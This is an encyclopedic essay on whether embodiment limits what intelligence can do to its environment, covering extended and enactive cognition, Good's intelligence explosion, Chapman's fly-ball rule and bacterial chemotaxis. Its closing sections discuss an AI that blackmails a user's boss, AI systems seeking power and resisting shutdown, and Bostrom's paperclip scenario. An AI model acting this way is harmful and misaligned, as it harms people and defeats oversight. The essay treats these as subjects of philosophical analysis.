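# Whether having a body and a place in the world limits what intelligence can do to its environment

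## The claim that a mind's body and surroundings limit its power

Every mind studied in nature belongs to a creature that has a body and lives in a particular place. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much follows from this. Since the middle of the twentieth century, some of them have expected machines to become far more intelligent than people and then remake the world or take charge of it. Their opponents make the limit claim, which holds that any intelligence is finite, has some kind of body and depends on particular surroundings, so none could overwhelm the physical environment that sustains it.

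*Artificial Intelligence is Situated*, an essay posted in May 2026 on a blog about art and teaching, presents an unusually complete version of this claim through a thought experiment. Any intelligent person placed in a vacuum, in total darkness, with nothing to stand on, may think as well as ever, but their intelligence is useless because their thinking has nothing to work on and nothing to keep it going. The essay concludes that intelligence belongs to a larger system of air, gravity, temperature, tools, language and other people, and does not travel with its owner in the way people imagine.

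The essayist then turns to superintelligence, a hypothetical system far better than any human or human organisation at almost all intellectual tasks. People who fear such a system think it might redesign its environment, break out of the ecosystem that constrains it and wipe humanity out. The essayist thinks they have the order of events wrong, because intelligence came out of a long adjustment to conditions that already existed. Even a machine would need materials, energy and a stable physical base before it could do anything. The essayist therefore considers it a mistake to picture intelligence as "a power that can outstrip the very conditions that make it possible".

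Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. Intelligence is a finite physical process.
2. It is partly made up of a body and a setting, or is at least adapted to them.
3. It depends on conditions that it did not create.
4. So it cannot outstrip those conditions.

### The premises and the theories behind them

Hardly anyone disputes that intelligence is finite and physical. According to *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026), any agent that can physically exist has limited memory, uses energy to process information at a limited rate, and learns about the world through a channel of limited capacity. Such an agent cannot hold a one-to-one copy of the world, so it has to work from a compressed model. Writers who take superintelligence seriously accept this too. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a mathematical ideal of an all-purpose agent, but also lists things that no agent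 can do. Some arrangements of matter are logically possible but cannot be reached with finite space and energy, and some problems have no computable solution. But many of the practical limits on computing describe only the worst case, and approximate methods often do well with far less computation, so even real limits may be far off.

The premise about dependence is nearly as safe. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) states it precisely. An agent has sensors, actuators (the parts it acts with) and a policy (the rule that determines what it does based on what it senses). In an embodied agent, all of these are part of the environment, so a change in the environment can change the agent. But the policy of a character in a computer simulation usually sits outside the simulated world, so nothing that happens to the character can damage the policy. Some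 cases fall in between, such as a simulated agent that loses its eyesight unless it keeps finding some resource. Living organisms are fully embodied, since the physical world can rearrange any part of them. It can also rearrange the computers that run an AI system, which stop working if they lose power.

The contested premise is that body and setting help make up the mind, and several theories support it. *Embodied cognition* is the view that thinking depends on, or partly consists of, the workings of a body, and not only those of a brain or program. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Embodied Cognition* treats it as a research programme more than a single doctrine. Its followers share the conviction that the standard picture of the mind as a computer in the skull overlooks the importance of the body. A mind is *situated* if it works in, and relies on, a particular physical and social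 setting. In an experiment by Martin and Schwartz that the encyclopedia describes, children were better at working out a quarter of eight when they could move pieces of pie than when they could only look at them.

James Gibson's *ecological* account of perception holds that animals perceive what their surroundings let them do, and that they do this directly and by moving, without first building an inner model. An *affordance* is something a thing lets a given creature do. For example, a chair affords sitting to a person. The *enactive* account holds that a mind arises from what a living thing does to keep itself alive, and that this activity gives the surroundings their meaning for it. Some philosophers use "enactive" more loosely, for theories about perception and movement only. The essayist uses a similar idea to argue that intelligence responds to needs, and that only living things have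 needs.

The boldest of these theories is that the mind can be *extended*, with some of its parts lying outside the body. *The extended mind* (Clark and Chalmers, 1998) compares two people who hear of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in the notebook he carries everywhere and goes there too. Since the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, just as she did before she remembered, and that the notebook held part of the belief. Their conclusion depends on how Otto uses the notebook, so it would not cover a guidebook that someone opens once. Otto seldom acts without consulting the notebook, can get at it easily and trusts what he finds in it. He also accepted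 each entry when he wrote it, though Clark and Chalmers are less sure that this condition matters.

### Constitution, dependence and limitation

Much of the limit claim's appeal comes from treating three different claims as one: that body and surroundings are parts of the mind (*constitution*), that the mind fails without them (*dependence*), and that the mind's power over them is small (*limitation*). The essayist argues for constitution and dependence, and then concludes that limitation is true.

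The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a scone to explain the difference between constitution and causal dependence. Baking powder and a hot oven both make the scone rise, but only the baking powder is part of it. Philosophers still disagree about whether bodies and notebooks are part of thinking or only affect it. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse defenders of constitution of wrongly inferring that whatever is connected to a process is part of it. In their example, a bowling ball's spin depends on the lane, but the spinning does not extend into the lane. Robert Rupert observes that an axe does not become part of the woman who chops down a tree with it, and sees no reason to treat a notebook differently. Defenders of constitution reply that they mean only tight causal loops, as when a writer's scribbling, reading and thinking keep altering one another. Others doubt that intelligence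 requires a body. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) holds that an intelligent system's symbols must be connected to the things they stand for, and that a system could have this connection without a body, though it concedes that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied form.

Judging the limit claim does not require settling this dispute, because even if a mind's body and surroundings are part of it, it does not follow that they limit its power. If anything, the opposite follows, since a mind that includes parts of its surroundings can grow by including more of them. Players of the computer game Tetris, for example, have to fit falling shapes into gaps, and they often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. In measurements that Clark and Chalmers report, this takes about 300 milliseconds, including the time to choose the button,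 while turning the shape in the imagination takes about 1,000. If the screen counts as part of the player's thinking, then the player does this part of the thinking more than three times as fast with it as without it. Clark and Chalmers also suggest that the sudden growth of human intellectual powers may owe as much to language, which let people spread their thinking into the world, as to any change inside the head.

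If tools, language and other people are parts of the mind, as the constitution view holds, then the vacuum experiment removes most of the mind before testing it. We can therefore learn little about what the whole mind can do from the weakness of what is left.

A mind's dependence on its body and surroundings does not show that they limit its power. A forest fire needs dry wood and oxygen, which it did not make, and it would go out in a vacuum, but it can still burn down the forest. A lion's jaws and a bulldozer's engine would also stop working in a vacuum, so failing there is not specific to intelligence, and it does not show how much any of these things can do in ordinary air.

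People have also worked in the vacuum of space since 1965, in suits that hold air, pressure and warmth. The essayist could fairly reply that a space suit carries a small piece of the Earth's conditions with it, and that producing one took farms, mines and factories on the ground. That reply shows that intelligence still depends on its surroundings, but it doesn't support the essayist's further claim that intelligence works only within a narrow range of conditions and quickly loses its use outside them. People used their intelligence within that range to extend it.

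To show that a mind's power is limited, the argument needs a premise about how much the mind can change its surroundings. Perhaps the surroundings permit only small changes, or perhaps the mind would break down before its changes became large. Either could be true in a particular case, but neither follows from having a body. The essayist's remark about a narrow band comes closest to supplying such a premise, but it generalises from humans and other animals to everything that could ever think. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, argues for as many as twenty-three separate constraints on general intelligence but acknowledges the same difficulty, that human intelligence is the only instance of general intelligence available for study. With only one example, it is hard to distinguish what any intelligence must have from what humans happen to have.

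### What "overwhelm" could mean

The argument's conclusion is as ambiguous as the steps leading to it. If "outstrip" means "do without", then step 4 only repeats step 3, and people who worry about superintelligence can accept it, because the machine they fear is one that needs electricity, metal and land, and gets them. The limit claim is interesting only if it denies that a mind could *overwhelm* its environment, and "overwhelm" has three senses.

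A mind might overwhelm its surroundings by transforming them. A&O's *INTELLIGENCE* reproduces a passage from *An Outline of Philosophy* in which Bertrand Russell calls every living thing "a sort of imperialist" that seeks to turn as much of its environment as possible into itself. Russell took the growth of the human population as a sign that human intelligence had mainly served this end.

Or it might prevail over the other agents in its surroundings. Alan Turing had this in mind in 1951, when he thought that machines, once they had begun to think, would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) places his remarks near the start of a timeline of such warnings. Turing was writing about machines outstripping human beings, while the essayist denies that anything can outstrip air, energy and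 matter. Both could be right, since a machine might outdo every human rival and still stop working when its power supply failed.

Finally, a mind might destroy the conditions of its own life, as a farming people does if it exhausts its soil, and this may not take much intelligence. Here the premise about dependence counts against the limit claim, because only a creature that depends on its surroundings can ruin itself by ruining them. The essayist mentions that small shifts in temperature, chemistry and biodiversity are already affecting humans and many other organisms. This is evidence that the system is fragile, which makes it easier to overwhelm in this sense than a robust one.

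An agent can have power in one of these senses but not in another. It could defeat its rivals by persuasion and leave the landscape as it was, or change a continent's vegetation without having any rivals or intending any change. So evidence for or against a limit on power in one sense may not apply to the others.

### The opposing picture

The best-known argument that a machine's body and surroundings would not limit its intelligence comes from the British mathematician I. J. Good (1962). He proposed starting with a machine that had the latent intelligence of a lizard. People could then build the equivalent of a human baby at many times the expense, and the equivalent of the baby Newton for a little more. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. There would then be "an explosive development in science".

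The classic statement came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could presumably design still better ones, and the result would "unquestionably" be an *intelligence explosion*, a runaway process that would leave human intelligence far behind (passage quoted in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*).

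Good's argument covers only the design of machines. Someone or something also has to build, power and test each one, and his definition does not include that work. A machine could surpass every human at all intellectual tasks and still have to wait for a factory to build what it designs. François Chollet and Francis Heylighen have raised the related question of whether a mind could grow powerful at all without a world to act on. None of this refutes Good, since better designers might also design faster factories, but the speed of the explosion depends on physical facts that his argument leaves out.

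The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the idea its modern vocabulary, defined a superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, including scientific creativity and social skills. The definition does not specify what the intellect is made of. A superintelligence could have a body and depend on its surroundings to any degree, so proving that all minds are embodied would not show that superintelligence is impossible.

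Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, also expected such an intellect to be powerful because humans dominate the Earth through their brains, not their muscles or teeth, and human brain power is "arguably" the main factor limiting how fast civilisation develops. If so, speeding up thought would speed up nearly everything. The text on Edge describes a "seed AI" that improves itself in ever faster cycles until it reaches superintelligence within weeks or even hours, after which all sorts of theoretically possible technologies could follow quickly. This supplies the missing premise about amounts, but it supports the opposite conclusion. A weakness of the argument is that once the slowest step in a process has been sped up, another step becomes the slowest. Even with limitless brain power, a civilisation's development would be held back by some other factor, and the length of the delay would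 depend on what that factor was.

Behind much of this thinking is a particular idea of what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions from psychologists and looked for what they had in common: an individual dealing with an environment it does not fully know, with some goal at which it can succeed or fail. They boiled these down to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned the phrase into a formula:

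Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ an environment. The agent sends actions to the environment, which sends back perceptions and rewards. V(π, μ) is the total reward, at most 1, that the agent can expect to collect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Simple environments count for more. One that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits about one in a million. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the sum of its weighted expected rewards over all computable environments. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier and that nobody could build. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that Υ is only asymptotically computable, meaning that a calculation can keep getting closer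 to the exact value but never finish.

In this scheme the agent is only a rule for choosing the next action. The environment can withhold rewards from it but cannot starve it, overheat it or unplug it. The definition therefore omits the physical dependence that is central to the limit claim, but does not deny it. The formula also does not imply that a highly intelligent agent can do whatever it likes. V depends on the environment as well as the agent, so even the best possible agent collects little reward in an environment that offers little to any agent.

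*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts the definition's link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor, the preference for simple hypotheses, that motivates the weights. Landgrebe and Smith (2021), in *An argument for the impossibility of machine intelligence*, object that the formula does not capture even an insect's intelligence. A predator actively watches its prey and follows it through changing surroundings, which they say a fixed description μ cannot represent. They also argue that the mathematics available to engineers could never produce a machine as intelligent as a bee, or one that could hold a real conversation. The claim about conversation proved wrong within a few years. Pothos and Widdows (2025), in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, call a discussion with a modern chatbot "undeniably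 human-like", even though they list embodiment among the things that chatbots lack. The objection about insects may still be valid, but it has a poor record as a guide to what machines cannot do.

*Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence* (Bennett, 2023) is a more careful attempt to derive a limit. Bennett starts from a flaw in the claims made for AIXI. What a program does depends on the machine that interprets it, so AIXI is the best possible agent only relative to a chosen interpreter, and the intelligence of software by itself has no objective meaning. Bennett calls the mistake "computational dualism", after Descartes's separation of mind from body, and proposes to treat the mind as part of its environment. Each body, whether an animal or one specific computer, can register and express only a finite number of facts. A task is a set of situations together with the correct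 responses to them. Many policies may fit the examples a learner has seen, and Bennett's earlier work showed that the learner does best to pick the "weakest", the one that rules out least, because it is the most likely to carry over to new cases. So with a given body, and if all tasks are equally likely, no learner can do more with its examples than one that always picks the weakest policy. Bennett infers that artificial general intelligence will be "safer, but more limited, than theorised".

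However, the bound applies only to learning with a fixed body. A system that acquires better sensors or hardware gets a new bound, and the mathematics does not determine how much a system that learns at the maximum rate could do to a coastline or an economy. Bennett's more useful contribution here is a measure of how much intelligence can help with a task. In some tasks the weakest correct policy is hardly weaker than the strongest, so a cleverer learner gains almost nothing. Bennett remarks that making people more intelligent would probably not improve their driving, and no amount of intelligence helps anyone find meaning in random noise. The extra amount that gets done when intelligence increases and everything else stays fixed is sometimes called the *returns to intelligence*. These returns may be close to zero for a competent driver, but they would be enormous for a whole civilisation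 if Bostrom is right about the rate-limiting factor.

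## Catching a fly ball: using the surroundings instead of calculating

Extra intelligence may add little to the skill of catching a fly ball, as with driving. When a batter hits a baseball high and far, an outfielder has a few seconds to get to where it will land. The outfielder could calculate the landing place. The Christian Science Monitor in 1995 called this "the old ballistic-missile problem", in which someone tracks the first part of a missile's climb and works out when and where it will land. To catch balls this way, a brain would need an *inner model*, which simulates the ball's flight faster than the ball actually flies.

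On Gibson's ecological account, a creature doesn't need such a model, because what it sees changes in regular ways as it moves, and it can steer by those changes. *Spatial Vision for Action* credits Gibson's books of 1966 and 1979 with introducing many scientists to this idea. Researchers then looked for the visual information that guides particular actions, such as the flow of motion across the visual field that may help a walker keep balance. Affordances, the actions that surroundings make possible for a creature, depend on both the surroundings and the creature. A fly ball affords catching to a fielder fast enough to reach it, but not to a slower one standing in the same place.

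Herbert Simon, a founder of artificial intelligence research, made a related point about an ant. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, he watches the ant cross a beach, turning aside for pebbles and climbing steep slopes at an angle, and sketches its winding path. The path is complicated because the beach is, and a machine with a few simple rules for slopes and obstacles might leave a similar one, though a friend who saw only the sketch might take it for the track of an expert skier or of a boat sailing upwind. Simon thought the same was true of people, whose behaviour looks complex mainly because their environment is. To argue this, he had to count everything a person remembers as part of the environment, which is a large exception because memory is much of what lets a person do more than an ant. Simon also noticed that the ant is easy to trap in a long detour, because it deals with each obstacle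 only on reaching it.

### Chapman's rule

In 1968 the physicist Seville Chapman showed how a fielder could reach a fly ball with a rule about as simple as the ant's. To see why it works, ignore air resistance and measure all heights from the level of the fielder's eyes. The ball leaves the bat with horizontal speed v and upward speed u, and gravity pulls it down with acceleration g. After t seconds its height is ut − gt²/2. It is back at eye level after T = 2u/g seconds, so u equals gT/2, and the height can be written as

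height = gt(T − t)/2

For a fielder standing at the landing point, the ball still has T − t seconds to travel at speed v, so its horizontal distance is v(T − t). The tangent of the angle of elevation (the angle at which the fielder looks up at the ball) is the height divided by this distance:

tan α = [gt(T − t)/2] ÷ [v(T − t)] = gt/(2v)

The remaining time, T − t, cancels out. Since g and v don't change during the flight, the tangent rises at a constant rate. As McLeod and Dienes (1996) describe Chapman's result, a fielder who stands still sees this only at the landing point.

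A running fielder can also make the tangent rise steadily. Suppose the fielder starts too deep and runs in at the constant speed w that brings them to the landing point just as the ball arrives. The gap between ball and fielder then closes at v + w, and the tangent is gt/(2(v + w)). It rises more slowly than before, but still at a constant rate.

If a ball has a horizontal speed of 15 metres per second and an upward speed of 20, and g is rounded to 10, it stays up for 4 seconds and lands 60 metres away. The table gives the tangent for four fielders.

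| Time | Height of ball | Standing at the landing point | Standing 20 m too deep | Standing 20 m too close | Starting 20 m too deep, running in at 5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 15 m | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| 2 s | 20 m | 0.67 | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| 3 s | 15 m | 1.00 | 0.43 | ball has passed overhead | 0.75 |

If the ball's rise in the fielder's view slows down, the fielder is too deep and should run in. If it speeds up, the fielder is too close and should run back. If it stays steady, the fielder is already doing the right thing. The fielder doesn't need to know the ball's speed or distance, the strength of gravity or the landing point.

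Conversely, a fielder who keeps the tangent rising until the ball is back at eye level will meet the ball, whatever the exact shape of its flight. The ball's height above the eye is then zero, so if it were still some distance away, the tangent would be zero too. But the tangent has been rising all along, so the ball must have reached the fielder. This helps explain why the rule can still work in moderate wind and air resistance, even though Chapman's formula leaves them out. The fielder keeps correcting small errors instead of relying on one forecast.

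### Tests on fielders

Fielders may not use Chapman's rule, even if it works. In *How Baseball Outfielders Determine Where to Run to Catch Fly Balls*, McBeath, Shaffer and Kaiser (1995) doubted that they did, because people are poor at judging whether something is speeding up. They proposed that fielders instead run so that the ball's image climbs in a straight line against the background, since people are much better at seeing whether a line bends. Fielders who do this should run along a curve, speeding up and then slowing down, whereas McBeath and colleagues took Chapman's rule to predict a straight path at constant speed.

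Two experiments tested this, each on two college students with some outfield experience. In the first, a camera on a tower filmed the students chasing balls launched from about 50 metres away. Of the 28 catches analysed, 71% followed a significantly curved path, 75% showed the predicted change of speed, and only 3% fitted the constant-speed prediction. In the second, the fielder carried a camera on one shoulder, and a straight line accounted for a median of 96% of the variation in the direction of the ball's image. But a steady rise also accounted for over 99% of the variation in the tangent, as Chapman's rule requires. The fielders satisfied both rules at once, so the experiment could not show which one they used.

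To separate the theories, Fink, Foo and Warren (2009) had players chase virtual balls. Eight baseball and four softball players wore head-mounted displays and ran in a space 40 feet square, according to Brown University (2010), where the work took place. In some trials the experimenters changed the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, making its path physically impossible. A fielder who had settled on a landing point from the early flight would then run to the wrong place, while one who followed Chapman's rule would adjust. The players' movements matched Chapman's rule and did not fit the straight-line theory or prediction from a mental model of the flight.

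This is good evidence that skilled players can catch a ball without predicting where it will land, but it does not show that they never make such a prediction. The most famous catch in baseball is hard to explain by the rule. In the 1954 World Series, Willie Mays turned his back on the ball, ran to the centre-field fence and caught it over his shoulder. Brown University's account suggests that he may have been partly lucky. *Keeping Your Eyes Continuously on the Ball While Running* describes a rival view, that Mays did as real fielders do and looked at the ball, predicted where it would land, ran there at full speed and waited. But McBeath and colleagues had observed that fielders usually catch the ball while still running, which is easier to explain if they are following a visual rule and do not know the landing point in advance.

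### Learning to see by moving

Supporters of the ecological and enactive accounts also hold that creatures learn to perceive by acting. Their best-known evidence comes from an experiment that Richard Held and Alan Hein published in 1963. They raised kittens in the dark, except for three hours a day in a lit carousel, where the kittens were placed in pairs. One kitten walked, and its movements pulled the other along, so both saw much the same things. After eight weeks, Held and Hein tested the kittens on a "visual cliff", which has a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had been pulled did not appear to.

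In a follow-up, Hein and colleagues let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The same kitten later passed the test with the eye it had used while walking and failed with the other, so riding probably hadn't just made the passengers timid or unwilling to walk. But other researchers had trouble repeating the original result, and in 1988 Walk and colleagues offered a different explanation. They gave some passive kittens toy cars to watch, and these kittens did learn to see depth. The earlier passengers may have lacked a reason to pay attention. If so, movement helps a kitten learn to see but isn't necessary.

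A skill learned by moving may also be shaped by the place where it was learned. McBeath, Nathan and colleagues (2008) point out in *Paradoxical pop-ups* that young baseball players practise on pop-ups (balls hit steeply upwards) that rarely climb above 50 feet. Those balls follow nearly the smooth curve that Chapman assumed. Major-league pop-ups may go more than twice as high, with heavy backspin. The air flowing past the spinning ball pushes against its forward motion as it rises, and the push reverses as it falls. In the paper's simulations, the path could come to a sharp point at the top or even make a loop. A fielder who follows the usual visual cues will run one way and then the other, and McBeath and colleagues think this explains some of the staggering that looks like a mistake. Infielders practise these catches a lot but seem to improve only a little.

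### Whether people also predict

People can predict a ball's flight when they have to. In an experiment by Bosco and colleagues, *Catching What We Can't See* (2012), people used a computer mouse to intercept simulated fly balls, some of which vanished before landing. *Filling gaps in visual motion for target capture*, a 2015 review, concludes that they relied mostly on prediction when the ball was hidden, and combined prediction with visual feedback when they could see it. Some of the flights were altered, and participants who had not seen these beforehand made the errors expected of people who assume normal gravity. *Flexible prediction of opponent motion with internal representation in interception behavior*, a 2021 study of people chasing one another, found that pursuers sometimes turned before their target did, which a purely reactive pursuer could not do.

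The disagreement is about what fielders do while the ball is in view. Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, argue that they predict then as well, and keep updating the prediction. In their model, the time left at the start of the flight is

time left = 2sγ̇/(gθ)

Here γ̇ is how fast the ball's angle of elevation is increasing and θ is how large the ball looks, both of which the eye can measure. The ball's real diameter, s, and gravity, g, do not appear in Chapman's rule. To test the model, Aguado and López-Moliner analysed how 11 people ran after virtual footballs when simulated gravity was normal, 10% stronger or 10% weaker. Under stronger gravity, people's paths bent away from the ball, while the optical rule predicted that they would run towards it. The predictive model fitted their paths if it gave about a fifth of the weight to Earth's gravity and the rest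 to the simulated gravity. The optical rule could not reproduce the pattern even with extra adjustable parameters.

Under normal gravity the two theories predict almost the same running, so this result is consistent with the one from Brown, but it weakens the inference that fielders have no use for a model. The balls landed only three metres from where each person started, which is a much smaller task than an outfielder's. Aguado and López-Moliner also allow that people may pick up the strength of gravity from what they see during the trials, without needing a stored picture of it. People may well use both methods. Aguado and López-Moliner describe a mathematical model by Belousov and colleagues in which it is best to follow the ball continuously in some conditions and to predict in others, for instance when there is little time to watch.

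Part of the dispute is over what counts as a model. Conant and Ashby claimed that anything that successfully regulates a system must be a model of it. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove a weaker version in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. An observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them, but the beliefs may be trivial, and they are part of the observer's description. In this sense even a fielder who only follows Chapman's rule has a model, and Gibson's followers could accept that without changing their position.

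*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves a stronger result, that any agent able to achieve a sufficiently varied set of goals, including goals that take several steps, must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof shows how to recover the model from the choices the agent makes when given different goals. If the agent can achieve every goal up to a planning depth of n, the error in the recovered model shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the depth halves the error. The original proof assumed that the agent could observe its whole environment, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) drops that assumption. Both proofs imply that an agent cannot become good at everything by collecting a few tricks like Chapman's, unless the tricks together contain the information that a model would.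 Neither proof requires the agent to picture the world or consult the model like a map.

### Leaving the ballpark

A fielder can use Chapman's rule to get to a ball, but not to judge whether the ball is worth chasing. Postma, Smith and colleagues (2017), in *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*, tried to extend the rule to that judgment by adding the fielder's top speed and acceleration, and concluded that people judge catchability in some other way. According to McBeath and colleagues, a fielder who follows the rival straight-line rule knows that the catch will come but not when, and they use this to explain why fielders run into walls while chasing balls they can't catch.

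More intelligence does little to reduce these limits for a fielder already under the ball, but they are limits on one method, and people have others. Engineers solve the same problem for missiles with radar and ballistics, without anyone having to run underneath. Robots can also catch by calculation. One of the two methods in *Agile Catching with Whole-Body MPC and Blackbox Policy Learning* (2023) is model predictive control, in which a computer repeatedly uses a model to predict the results of possible movements before choosing one. McBeath and colleagues also used calculation to find one reason why high pop-ups fool good players, which players had not discovered in decades of fielding them.

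Calculation also depends on regularities. Chapman wrongly thought that air resistance and spin hardly mattered. A fielder who computed a landing point on that assumption would run to the wrong place, while one who used the rule would usually correct the error on the way. The simpler method may therefore be better for a routine catch. The advantage of a model is that people can adapt it to prepare for places where they have never caught anything. They can add air resistance, remove it for the Moon, or include the thrust of a rocket.

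## Bacteria: needs, meaning and the oxygen in the air

A bacterium has no brain and no map, and it finds food by a rule about as simple as Chapman's. *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut, swims in a roughly straight line for about a second, tumbles briefly and sets off in a random new direction. As it swims, it senses chemically whether there is more sugar around it than there was a few seconds ago. If there is, it tumbles less often, so its runs towards the sugar last longer than its runs away, and it gradually drifts to where the sugar is.

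Unlike a fielder, who can walk off the field, a bacterium has to keep finding food or it will die. Supporters of the enactive account think this difference explains why anything matters to a living creature, and some conclude that a machine with nothing at stake cannot be truly intelligent or will never want power. Bacteria are also one of the hardest cases for the claim that having a body and a place in the world limits what intelligence can do to its environment, because another kind of bacterium put the oxygen in the air.

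### A cell that makes itself

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things differ from machines by *autopoiesis*, or self-production. A cell's membrane keeps its chemicals close enough together to react, and those reactions produce the molecules of the membrane, among other things. The cell is thus always making its own parts, including the membrane its reactions depend on. A car factory, by contrast, makes cars, and other factories make its machines. Maturana and Varela called such a system *allopoietic*, meaning that it produces something other than itself.

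Varela, the philosopher Evan Thompson and the psychologist Eleanor Rosch introduced the enactive approach in their 1991 book *The Embodied Mind*. Varela and Thompson later used the bacterium as their standard example of how a creature's needs give its surroundings meaning. A sugar molecule exists whether or not anything eats it, but it is food only for a cell that can use it to stay alive. Enactivists use the term *sense-making* for relating to the world as a place of things that help or harm. Any two things resemble each other in countless ways, and *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) suggests that sense-making also solves the practical problem of which resemblances to notice, because a creature's needs determine which ones matter.

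The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that autopoiesis alone does not explain sense-making. A cell either produces itself or it doesn't. If nothing else mattered, every state short of death would be equally good, and a hungry bacterium would have no reason to move before it starved. Di Paolo therefore added *adaptivity*, the ability to detect a drift towards death and act against it. Enactivists also stress that life is *precarious*, meaning that each process in a cell would run down if the others stopped supporting it, so the cell has to stay active to survive.

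It is less clear that the sugar means anything to the bacterium as it swims. In 1969 the biochemist Julius Adler showed that *E. coli* is attracted to some chemicals it cannot use, and that mutants unable to digest a particular sugar still swim towards it. Their receptors respond to the molecule whether or not it feeds them. The psychologist Donald Campbell's idea of a *vicarious selector*, which Heylighen (2026) uses in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, would account for this. A vicarious selector is an internal mechanism that rules out a bad move before natural selection eliminates the organism for making it. For example, an animal spits out a bitter berry because bitterness usually goes with poison. Such mechanisms can be wrong, since some sweet fruits are poisonous. If a sugar receptor is also a vicarious selector, then the need for food shaped how bacteria swim largely in the past,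 by eliminating those with worse receptors. A bacterium could swim in the same way even if sugar meant nothing to it.

### The argument that intelligence needs stakes

Heylighen, a cyberneticist in Brussels, builds on these ideas to argue that people need not fear that AI will want to dominate them. An organism takes in food and energy, uses them to build and repair itself, and gets rid of the waste. Rivers and flames also last only as long as something flows through them, but outside forces drive that flow. Evolution has given living things an internal drive to keep it going. Whatever helps them do this is good for them and whatever hinders it is bad, and Heylighen traces all values, including human ones, back to this distinction.

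An AI system has nothing of the kind to maintain. If its data centre lost electricity or cooling, the AI would stop, and the staff would have to restore the supply. The AI produces answers for people and gets its goals from them, which Heylighen calls being *allotelic*. *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?* (Bruiger, 2018) had drawn much the same contrast between an organism, whose main product is itself, and a machine, which has only the priorities of its programmers.

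On this account, the desire for power comes from competition. Animals that fought for scarce food and mates left more descendants, and humans inherited the tendency. But people choose AI systems that are useful, which favours submissive systems, even ones that flatter their users. Heylighen doubts that a robot body would make much difference. A robot consists mostly of hard, inert parts and needs only to recharge its batteries, while an organism responds to tiny changes in its own chemistry.

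This is milder than the claim that nothing can be intelligent without needs. Heylighen calls today's chatbots intelligent and thinks they absorbed values from the human writing they learned from. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* finds more missing in supervised learning, where a program learns from examples that people have labelled. Such a program neither judges its own performance nor has its own standard of success.

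Enactivists disagree about whether a machine could have stakes. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a strict school that ties autonomy to metabolism and a "soft" one that would accept an artificial form of self-maintenance. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist who thinks consciousness depends on biology, concedes that robots could really need energy and need to keep their structure intact, though he does not think this would amount to autopoiesis. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026), which quotes the concession, describes an artificial agent that chooses its actions by weighing several needs. The agent keeps these needs separate, so a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

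In *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is "just a difficult and long-spanning goal". The physical world is varied and keeps changing, so staying alive in it takes intelligence, but another goal could be as demanding. An enactivist could answer that a goal set by someone else would never be the machine's own. That may affect whether a machine can suffer, but it matters much less to what the machine can do. According to Ma and Narayanan, a program that cares about nothing and only follows instructions could still be intelligent if it achieves its goals effectively.

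Something without needs can still affect its environment. Heylighen gives a river as an example of something that doesn't care what happens to it, yet rivers cut canyons. He also imagines an AI that tries to save its user's job by looking for material to blackmail the user's boss. He expects training to prevent such obvious wrongs. But the AI in this example isn't pursuing anything for itself, and it still tries to harm someone as a means to what its user wants.

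The general worry is that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power, more resources and no danger of being switched off, so a capable machine might seek these things whatever people had asked it to do. In Bostrom's well-known example, a superintelligent system told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole Earth into paperclips, people included. Heylighen thinks this could not happen, partly because a single-minded planner would face far too many options to work through. A language model avoids this problem by choosing steps that are plausible given what people have written, and feeding people into a paperclip factory would never be plausible by that standard.

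Heylighen may well be right about the factory, but his argument is weaker for less extreme steps. He supposes that the texts a model learns from are very unlikely to contain plans for murder, theft or the overthrow of a government. Yet crime novels and history books contain many such plans, and Heylighen himself observes that history is full of wars, coups and poisonings. Seeking money, allies and security is also among the most plausible things a person in a story can do. A system that imitates human reasoning could therefore learn human strategies for gaining power even if it doesn't need power.

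### Machines that copy themselves

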